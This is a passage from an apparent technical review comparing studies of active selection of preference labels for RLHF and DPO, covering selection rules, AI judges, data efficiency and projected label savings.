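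Lin and colleagues report that their method got higher average scores than random choice for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on both datasets. The gains again appear only as curves, and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds. A rival rule that favors large score gaps did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2. In one setting, all the methods had similar scores in the last round. Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected with larger models, and that very noisy labels also make the methods perform alike.

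Lin and colleagues also tested whether the best data depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different texts and then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. Labels selected for one model may therefore be less useful for training the next, a risk that randomly selected labels don't carry.

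### Why the results differ

| Study | Labels from | Results judged by | Labels bought | Candidates per label | Seeds | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | people | people | 4,096 | 16 | 5 | no significant gain |
| Belakaria and colleagues | people | GPT-4o | 28,672 | 6 | not stated | win rate up to 5% higher |
| Shen and colleagues | reward model | reward model | 125 to 1,000 per round | 20 to 160 | 5 | better, shown as curves |
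| Lin and colleagues | reward model | reward model | 50 per round | 60 | not stated | better, shown as curves |

Much of the disagreement between the tests disappears once they are sorted by labeller. In the last two rows, a single model with a fixed scoring function gave all the labels. Its preferences are probably much easier for another network to learn than those of a group of people who disagree. Using the same kind of model to judge the results makes the test easier still, because the trained model scores higher for copying the labeller's biases. If a golden reward model overrates long answers, a selection rule will look more efficient when the trained model learns that bias sooner. These results show that selection can help a model learn to imitate a reward model faster. It could save far fewer human labels, especially if, as Lin and colleagues expect, noise makes selection rules perform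 alike.

Small label budgets don't explain the pattern well. Selection should help most when labels are scarce, and the two tests with simulated labellers did collect labels in small batches. But Gleave and Irving saw no significant gain with 1,024 labels, while Belakaria and colleagues reported one with 28,672. The number of candidate pairs doesn't explain this difference either, because Belakaria and colleagues gave their selection rule fewer pairs to choose from.

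In the simulated tests, D-optimal design beat selection by closeness to a tie. The choice of rule can't explain why the two human replays differed, though, since both tried a tie rule. Neither replay tried D-optimal design, so the table has no evidence from human labels on the rule that did best in simulation.

Better representations are a more plausible cause. Shen and colleagues used embeddings from language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and they suspect that human preferences are already close to a linear function of such features. If so, the formulas for linear models should estimate uncertainty fairly well without an ensemble, avoiding the problem of members that are too alike. Gleave and Irving had a much weaker model, and even their version with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with people only 64.8% of the time after training on all the labels. However, good representations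 also help the random baseline. This may be why Lin and colleagues found that the methods performed more alike on larger models, and why Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found a negligible advantage for selection with modern models.

Some comparisons between rules use weak baselines. In the ActiveDPO tests, APO kept choosing from old responses while ActiveDPO received new ones from the latest model, so part of ActiveDPO's lead over APO may come from the newer responses. This doesn't affect the comparison with random choice. Imprecision is the bigger problem in the human replays. Gleave and Irving's test was too noisy to rule out a modest gain. The number of seeds in the Sharpe-ratio test isn't stated, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain was luck. A small real benefit from selection on human labels would be consistent with both results.

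A better test would be to run D-optimal selection on the 2020 human comparisons using embeddings from a current language model, with enough seeds to detect a one-point difference, and to judge the results on the held-out human comparisons. This would require no new labels and little computing time, since Shen and colleagues can retrain their small network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes.

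## Tests of selection with AI labellers and a fixed set of prompts

A replay of stored human labels can test a selection rule only on pairs that people have already compared, but an AI judge can label any pair. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to compare nine ways of choosing pairs. They had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, which produced about 1.8 million responses. At one response a minute, a person would need almost 15 years of full-time work to read them all. The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored them in about 600 GPU-hours.

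### What an AI judge leaves out of the test

The judge marked each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each mark, the researchers averaged the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of using the single digit it would have printed. A probability of 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, for example, made a mark of 4.4. The response with the higher average over the four marks won the comparison. When the judge reasoned before marking, it usually put all its probability on one digit, and its agreement with the dataset's original preferences fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

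A labeller like this doesn't tire, and it takes no longer over a close call than an easy one. It is also consistent, so a response that scores 4.4 beats one that scores 4.3 every time, although people might split almost evenly over the two. The labels therefore contain no aleatoric uncertainty, and a rule does no worse for failing to separate a lack of knowledge from disagreement between labellers. That should favour rules that seek uncertain pairs.

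### How the rules choose one pair from 30 responses

ActiveUltraFeedback works through the prompts in batches of 64. An ensemble on top of a frozen reward model estimates a score $r_j$ for each response and a standard deviation $s_j$, which give an upper and a lower bound:

$$\overline r_j=r_j+\beta s_j,\qquad \underline r_j=r_j-\beta s_j$$

A selection rule picks one pair of responses per prompt, the judge labels it, and the ensemble trains on the labels collected so far. Every prompt gets exactly one label, so the rule chooses only which responses to compare.

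Three of the rules come from earlier work. InfoMax picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain, as measured by the range of plausible win probabilities:

$$\arg\max_{j\neq k}\ \sigma(\overline r_j-\underline r_k)-\sigma(\underline r_j-\overline r_k)$$

Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) chooses each response by a separate round of Thompson sampling. MaxMinLCB takes the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response against which that chance is lowest. Both methods are designed to find the best response.

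Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that look for a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the bounds allow:

$$\arg\max_{j\neq k}\ \sigma(\overline r_j-\underline r_k)$$

Since $\sigma$ only rises, this amounts to taking the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) makes two independent sets of draws, $u_j$ and $v_j$, uniformly between the bounds, and takes the best response from one set and the worst from the other:

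$$y_1=\arg\max_j u_j,\qquad y_2=\arg\min_j v_j$$

These rules behave differently on the four responses from the earlier example. With $\beta=1$, the bounds lie one standard error above and below each score: 2.7 to 3.3 for P, 2.5 to 3.1 for Q, −1.5 to 1.5 for R and −3.5 to −0.5 for S.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | R and S | R's chance of winning could be anything from 27% to 99% |
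| DTS, MaxMinLCB | P and Q | only these two could be the best |
| DeltaUCB | P and S | the gap could be as large as 6.8 |
| DRTS | P and S in 73% of cases, Q and S in 21% | P usually draws highest and S lowest |

### What the chosen pairs were worth

The researchers trained two kinds of model on each finished dataset, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had not yet been trained on preferences. They trained a language model with DPO and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), following instructions that a program can check (IFEval), avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the starting model scored 0.506 across the first four tests and 0.290 on the last. The table also includes two other methods. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and keeps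 the best and the worst, while the original UltraFeedback method has the judge score four responses and pairs the best with one of the others.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Judge's mean score, winner and loser | Mean gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4 | 4.75 and 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
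| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 and 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

After DPO, models trained on pairs chosen by either new rule improved more than twice as much as models trained on randomly chosen pairs. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of the selected pairs gave better models than training on 60,000 random ones, a 6- to 12-fold gain in data efficiency. The gain was only 1.5-fold for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without selection.

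Even the figure of 1.5 is doubtful. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward models gained 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 with random choice. The gains after DPO held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101. One likely reason for the drop is that the main results used the best of twelve settings for each active rule, chosen by performance on the same benchmarks, while random choice had no settings to tune.

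Much of the gain with DPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI model judges the answers. On the other three tests, DRTS gained an average of 0.083 in the main results, compared with 0.036 for random choice. The training method matters too. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and doesn't use the starting model as a reference, random choice gained 0.166, close to 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. Random choice needed a large dataset to reach that gain.

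DRTS gained much less when the smaller models were removed from the pool, and this is the result that should worry a developer most. With all 30 models, it gained 0.112. With only the 15 largest, it gained 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest, it gained 0.090, so the rule works by pairing strong models with weak ones. In ordinary RLHF, both responses come from the model in training, and such wide gaps between responses may be rare. Oh and colleagues, who found a negligible advantage for selection, also used a rule that sought large gaps, but among responses from a single model.

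The label count leaves out earlier preference data and computing. The ensemble is built on a public reward model already trained on other people's preference data, which gave the selector a lot of information before its first label. Writing 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU hours, and the selection itself took 32. Random choice needs only two responses per prompt. If the hours are spread evenly over responses, writing and judging 60,000 random pairs takes about 80 GPU hours, while selecting pairs on 10,000 prompts takes about 112. Selection would therefore save no computing with an AI judge, but if people labelled the pairs at a dollar each, needing 50,000 fewer labels would save 50,000 dollars.

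### The rule that needed no labels

DeltaQwen scored highest after DPO without using any labels. It always pairs a response from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B and counts the larger model's response as preferred. The idea comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could write a better one itself.

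Their simplest experiment used a model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81, because DPO had trained it to use more headings without limiting it to three. Fine-tuning the original model to imitate the three-heading responses instead lowered the number to 4.4.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this for logistic regression, with a student that learns to prefer one teacher's answers over a weaker teacher's. On average, each update moves the student's weights in the direction

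$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ belongs to the stronger teacher and $\theta_r$ to the weaker one. If the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, this difference points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. The teachers' errors also push the student around, but in high dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy would improve a student with 80%.

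At full scale, Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 starting model on pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, always labelling the larger model's response as better. The Tülu model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o had labelled for about 10,000 dollars, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it disagreed with about a fifth of the size-based labels, but training on its labels gave 62.9, so relabelling did not improve the result.

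For DPO on common benchmarks, then, most of the benefit seems to come from which responses are paired. This fits the earlier point that a pair with one clearly better response can be a good example for DPO even though its label carries little information. Much of the apparent saving from DRTS and DeltaUCB may therefore come from finding pairs that hardly needed a label.

A direct test would skip the judge and have the public reward model pick the best and worst of the 30 responses. The closest evidence suggests that the judge helped. In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with those of a related reward model, and the fine-tuned models got significantly worse, even though that reward model does better than the judge on RewardBench 2.

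DeltaQwen's reward model also gained only 0.100, far less than random choice. Melikidze and colleagues put this down to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how this could go wrong. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the preferred response with accuracy

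$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, picking the response with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the larger model's response 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this figure. In one dataset made with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs. A reward model can do well on such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which is little help when it judges responses from other models.

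Curci and colleagues found that the problem can also affect DPO. When they trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on judged responses from many models, its average score rose by 4.8 points. When they used unjudged data from single pairs of models, it fell by 0.14 points on average. Unjudged responses from nine models helped three of the four models tested, but the gains were well below those from judged data. This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data on two larger starting models. Nobody has yet explained the difference, so skipping the labels is risky.

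Combining label-free pairs with pairs judged by an AI model may be the safest choice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model trained on both, with GPT as the judge, and the two kinds of pairs improved different benchmarks.

### Why uncertain pairs did worse than random ones

InfoMax gained about a third as much as random choice after DPO, even though the judge's labels had no noise to use up its label budget. Large recent models nearly always got high marks from the judge, so the ensemble had little uncertainty about them. Small, old models were erratic, so InfoMax kept choosing their responses. The preferred responses in its pairs averaged 3.67, barely above the rejected responses in random pairs, so DPO trained the model to prefer one mediocre response to another.

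DTS and MaxMinLCB failed in the opposite way. They found excellent responses but paired them with each other. DPO lowers the probability of the losing response relative to the winner, and here the loser was nearly as good. Geng and colleagues found that such pairs can make a model worse. Only two of their 21 combinations of Qwen models did this, and both included the 72-billion-parameter model, paired once with the 32-billion model and once with the 14-billion one. In both cases, training lowered the probability of the winning responses as well as the losing ones.

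These results don't refute the theory that favours near-ties. Zhao and Jun's guarantee is for a reward model that has to rank every pair correctly, and InfoMax produced a decent reward model. It gained 0.297, against 0.278 for random choice, although Melikidze and colleagues would treat that difference of 0.019 as noise because it is under 0.02. DPO also needs the winning response to be worth imitating, or at least clearly better than the loser.

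Other experiments seem to show that small gaps are best for DPO too, but they measure gaps in the implied score, which reflects what the language model has learned so far, while DRTS and DeltaUCB use gaps in a separate reward model's score. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected pairs with small implied-score gaps and beat training on the full dataset in 88% of cases. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of gap, so a pair's gap can easily be large by one measure and small by the other.

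Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two gaps by selecting pairs where the reward model's gap most exceeds the implied gap. These pairs have a clear winner that the language model hasn't yet learned to favour. They report better results than with either gap alone. The method still depends on the reward model being right, and *Less is More* found that pairs with the widest gap according to one strong reward model could be ambiguous according to another.

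### A tournament where near-ties won

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report a large saving from a rule that seeks near-ties. They test it in a simulation, with no language model or AI judge, on 100 items whose hidden values are drawn from a normal distribution. For each pair compared, a formula picks the winner at random, with odds that depend on the two values. Draws are also possible, with a probability of one third for equal items and less as the gap widens. They measure success by the correlation between the estimated and hidden values.

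Their method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss tournament format from chess, in which players play opponents with similar scores. In each round, it pairs the items with the largest $p(1-p)$, calculated from their current ratings, then updates the ratings.

Averaged over 100 random seeds, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it, and counting each item's wins over complete rounds of all 4,950 possible pairs needed more than 15,000. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe these results as 86% and 83% greater data efficiency, which in this report's terms are data efficiency gains of about 7 and 6. They say that Swiss InfoGain also performed best at a budget of about 550 comparisons, but the percentages match only the 2,500 figure.

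The random baseline looks weak. Its Bradley-Terry fit stops after 20 small steps, whether or not it has converged, so some of the gain over it may come from poor fitting. The budgets are also very different from those in RLHF. With 2,500 comparisons, each item appears in about 50, while a response in a preference dataset usually appears in one or a few. A reward model also has to generalise to responses nobody has compared, but this simulation has no text or features to generalise from.

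Choosing near-ties works best here because the task matches the theory. Every item's value counts equally, the labeller follows a known formula, and no language model trains on the winners. Tournament rounds probably also help by spreading the comparisons over all the items, whereas the tie rule in Zhao and Jun's simulation concentrated them on one group.

### Whether people would give the same labels

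Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human preferences collected for AlpacaEval 62.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Studies of other judges and tasks report higher agreement, usually as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge checked responses against written rules and agreed in 86.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71, about as well as the people agreed with one another. For advice on software design, *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between human experts.

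Human inconsistency doesn't always explain why people and AI judges disagree. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97, so inconsistency could hardly explain a large disagreement with an AI judge. Curci and colleagues list length, formatting and similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the response as sources of bias in AI judges. Similarity could matter in ActiveUltraFeedback, where the judge is one of the 30 models that wrote responses and seven others are related to it. The mathematics test is less exposed to this bias because its answers are right or wrong. DRTS gained 0.057 on that test over five seeds, compared with 0.024 for random choice in the main results.

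People would probably agree with the judge more often on the pairs that DRTS and DeltaUCB choose, which are more than 2.5 points apart on a five-point scale, than on the near-equal pairs that DTS chooses. The judge's labels for pairs with wide gaps should therefore match people's fairly well. For near-equal pairs, the judge's label may reflect a difference in score too small for any person to notice.

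On contested subjects, people may not share an answer for an AI judge to match. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges agree with one another more than people do and can hide disagreement that matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different pools of human annotators often give different answers on individual items. A selection rule that looks efficient with one consistent judge could use many human labels on items where annotator pools disagree.

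## Tests of selection while the model is being trained

In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues chose from responses that other models had written. A developer can instead have the model in training write new candidates after every round of labels, so the labels apply to the kind of response it currently writes. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that such a system needed less than a tenth of the usual number of labels. A month later, another group found that selection during training worked no better than random choice.

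### Offline, periodic and online collection

In offline collection, the starting language model generates all the responses, annotators label them, and the developer trains the reward model and the language model once. In periodic collection, the developer repeats this cycle several times, using the latest language model to generate the responses for each cycle. In online collection, the developer updates both models after every small batch of labels.

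Labels on the model's current responses can be more useful than offline labels because training moves the model away from the responses it started with. Suppose the starting model's responses have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training has raised the typical score to 2. The starting model's responses score 2 or higher only 2.3% of the time. Both responses in a random pair score that high about once in 1,900 pairs, so only about 100 of 200,000 offline labels compare two responses at that level. Beyond what those labels provide, the reward model has to extrapolate from worse responses.

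Part of the advantage of online training doesn't depend on new human labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with the same loss on either a fixed set of responses (offline) or the model's own responses (online). A preference model fitted to the original human data labelled the new responses, so both methods relied on the same human judgements. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, according to a separate preference model, even though the researchers had tuned only the offline method extensively.

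Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the online responses convincingly explained it, and larger models didn't close it. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training improved when the responses in the fixed dataset came from a model close to the one being trained.

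This finding matters most for DPO on a fixed dataset. In ordinary RLHF, the language model trains on its own responses, even when all the labels were collected earlier. Google DeepMind's "offline RLHF" baseline does this, so it already has much of the advantage that Tang and colleagues measured.

### A forerunner with a fixed language model

Google DeepMind first tested selection without training the language model. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small model, write 100 responses to each prompt. They used a selection rule to choose two of these for a simulated labeller to compare, and trained a reward model on the labeller's preferences. To test the reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and measured how often the labeller preferred that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

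The simulated labeller was a larger reward model trained on human preferences. It drew its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so when shown the same pair twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average. A labeller that chose one response 75% of the time and the other 25% on every pair would be about as consistent.

Double Thompson sampling did best over five seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of random choice with 30,000. The ensemble-variance rule, which the paper calls infomax, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor.

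The test suits a rule that targets the best responses, because the reward model has to find a winner among 100 candidates and a random pair contains two of the top ten less than 1% of the time. All the curves levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models, which were small networks trained on top of a frozen language model.

### The 2026 experiment

Several of the same researchers then trained the language model as well, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. The simulated labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. As before, it chose between responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

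Each round of the full method has four steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the winner of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the pair on which the predictions vary most goes to the labeller.
3. The reward models learn from the 64 answers.
4. The language model learns from the updated scores.

The ensemble consists of small networks on top of a shared language model. Each member adds two of these networks together:

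$$r_m(x,y)=f_m(x,y)+g_m(x,y)$$

The first, $f_m$, has fixed random weights, and the second, $g_m$, learns from the labels. On familiar kinds of response, $g_m$ learns to compensate for $f_m$, so the members agree. On unfamiliar ones, the random parts still differ, so the members disagree. This adds some of the variety that Gleave and Irving thought their ensembles lacked, although all 100 members still share one language model.

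The whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. It measures disagreement much more precisely than the three reward models in the 2017 robotics experiments. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 100% of the true variance with three members and 14% with 100 members.

In the paper's example of what the rule picks, a prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The ensemble disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most about "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a label would be informative. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a similar rule did worse than random choice because it kept choosing responses from old, erratic models. Here all the candidates come from one model that keeps improving, so an uncertain pair is less likely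 to consist of two poor responses.

### The small positive term

Google DeepMind's earlier attempts at online training improved for a while and then collapsed. To see how the researchers fixed this, suppose the reward model predicts that response $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $p$. The language model then changes the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where a positive value makes $y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. If $p=0.73$ and $\epsilon=0$, the better response gets a signal of 0.23 and the worse one gets −0.23. The researchers' fix was to make $\epsilon$ a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. With $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, the signals become 0.24 and −0.22. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse, but produced worse models.

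The nudge probably works because of how the model samples. When it writes candidates, it draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the five it considers most likely. A negative signal lowers the probability of a sampled token, and some of that probability can go to tokens outside the top five. The model never samples those while collecting labels, so the reward model gets no chance to penalise them. If $S$ is the set of the five likeliest tokens, the average effect of the nudge on a randomly drawn token is in the direction

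$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid S)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\nabla\log\pi(S)$$

which raises the total probability of the top five and pulls it back from the rest. If the model sampled from all tokens, $\pi(S)$ would always be 1 and this average would be zero.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is also weaker than usual, because the algorithm measures drift from a moving average of the model's recent weights. The model can therefore end up far from where it started if it changes slowly.

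### What online updating and selection each contributed

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method performed as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000, more than a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Performance was measured as the probability that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

The researchers also tested periodic collection and online collection with random pairs. Both did better than offline collection, and the full method did best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, similarly concludes that the two simpler methods help but don't match the full method. The researchers' paper shows these two methods only as curves, without stating how many labels either one saves, so the tenfold gain can't be divided exactly between online updating and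 selection. The two contributions multiply, so if online updating alone gave a twofold gain, selection would have to supply a further fivefold gain.

Comparing the two online methods isolates the effect of selection fairly well, because both generate 16 responses per prompt and update the models in nearly the same way. The full method also has a larger network on top of its reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger network did not help the other methods.

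The online and offline methods differ in several ways besides when labels are collected. The online method uses the nudge and trains the language model on the two responses, out of 16, that the reward model scores highest and lowest, while the offline method trains on random pairs. Some of the gain credited to online updating may therefore come from better use of the reward model, which a developer could copy without collecting labels online.

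Periodic collection had little chance to help when labels were few, because it retrained only after every 25,600. At 20,000 labels, it was still identical to offline collection. More frequent retraining helps more but takes more computation, since each cycle trains both models from scratch.

Online collection also requires fast annotators. At 64 labels a round, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. If the labels arrived in weekly batches, as in the contracts Lambert describes, the rounds would take six years. A developer would need annotators on call, or comparisons from people already using the product.

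### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues expect the gain to reach 1,000 at a million labels. They fitted a curve to the results of each method:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve crosses 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the losses shrink. Every doubling of the labels multiplies the share of losses by $2^{-b}$. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match $n$ selected ones:

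$$n_{\text{offline}}=a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{selected}}}\right)^{k},\qquad k=\frac{b_{\text{selected}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}$$

If $k$ is 1, the gain stays the same at every budget, and if it is larger, the gain keeps growing. The two matches in the paper, 20,000 selected labels with 200,000 offline ones and 1 million with 1 billion, imply

$$k=\frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50}\approx 2.18$$

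The table keeps the measured match at 20,000 labels fixed and changes only $k$.

| Ratio of exponents, $k$ | Offline labels that match 1 million selected ones | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

The projected gain would fall to about 460 if the offline exponent were 10% higher than the fitted value, and rise to about 2,600 if it were 10% lower. One billion labels is also 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run used, and the experiment provides no evidence that the offline curve keeps its shape that far out.

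The formula's shape is doubtful at high win rates, because it lets both methods approach 100%. Some prompts have an answer that can't be improved. If the starting model already gives that answer on 10% of prompts, the labeller will choose each side about half the time on those prompts, and no method can win more than 95% overall. In the 2024 experiment, all the curves levelled off. If that happens here, the gain could be much smaller or much larger than 1,000, depending on which curve flattens first.

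Testing this with a billion human labels would cost a billion dollars even at a dollar each, so nobody is likely to do it. But the same fit predicts that 40,000 selected labels would match about 900,000 offline ones, and researchers could test that with the simulated labeller.

### Savings over random pairs in online training

The earlier *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used online training with random pairs as its baseline, so its headline figure is closer to the effect of selection alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A public reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Their method, SEA, chooses one response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the response whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels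 as random online training to reach the same win rates.

Only part of that saving comes from selection, because SEA also trains the language model on extra pairs that the ensemble labels without human input. In a test with the smallest model, selection helped without these extra pairs, and adding them helped further.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared three selection rules. SEA's rule produced the best final model, and selecting purely by uncertainty came second. Double Thompson sampling, which did best in Google DeepMind's 2024 study, came last. It pairs good responses with each other, a weakness also seen in ActiveUltraFeedback. But it showed the labeller the best responses during training, which is useful when the labellers are a product's ordinary users.

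Two older methods did worse. Active Preference Learning (APL) saved many labels on the smallest model, but performed almost the same as random choice at 6.9 billion parameters. XPO, which adds a bonus to the DPO loss to encourage the model to write unfamiliar responses, helped slightly on the smallest model but did worse than random online training on the larger ones. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that such bonuses are usually the same for every task, and proposes setting them from the data collected so far.

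SEA still did best when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as labeller, but the results became more erratic. APL learned quickly but random choice overtook it, while XPO started badly and finished ahead of random choice.

### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

Oh and colleagues tested a version of APL on newer models. At each step, the rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. Entropy is high when the language model assigns low probability to its own responses. Among the responses to those prompts, the rule picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied score, whereas the rule that Belakaria and colleagues tested did the opposite.

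The experiment covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the labels came from three reward models of different quality and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers ran each combination with three seeds. They measured the win rate against the starting model and checked whether the trained model had become worse at seven standard benchmarks.

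Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeller and model. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, random choice was ahead by 4 to 7 points with all three GPT-5 labellers. Oh and colleagues think a modern model's own responses are already so informative that careful selection adds little.

Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. This matters a lot when an AI model supplies cheap labels, but much less when people label the pairs. Even if all 625 training steps needed a full cycle, selection would add about 30 GPU hours. At ten dollars an hour, that is $300, the price of only 300 human labels at one dollar each.

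The researchers found a benefit only in runs prone to collapse. In the harmlessness runs with Gemma-2B and the Beaver reward model as labeller, random choice lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, while selection left it unchanged. In one example of collapse with this model and labeller, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the win rate rose above 70%, apparently because the reward model scored empty answers as harmless.

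In the full results, selection led by more than 2 points in win rate only where random choice had lost at least 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average. Selection's apparent successes may therefore just be cases where a random run collapsed. The averages and their spread suggest that one run out of three collapsed in each of these cases. If so, random choice collapsed in six runs out of 81 and selection in three, a difference that could easily be chance. The three collapses under selection were all on general instructions, so selection does not reliably prevent collapse.

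### Why the results clash

| | Asghari and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 7 billion |
| Selection rule | largest ensemble variance | Thompson sampling, then most uncertain opponent | high-entropy prompts, then largest implied gap |
| Estimate of epistemic uncertainty | ensemble of 100 | ensemble | none |
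| Training of the language model | reinforcement learning with a reward model | DPO and similar losses | DPO |
| Baseline for the main result | offline training | online, random pairs | online, random pairs |
| Results judged by | the labeller | the labeller | the labeller and seven benchmarks |
| Main result | gain of more than 10 | gain of 2 to 5 | no consistent gain |

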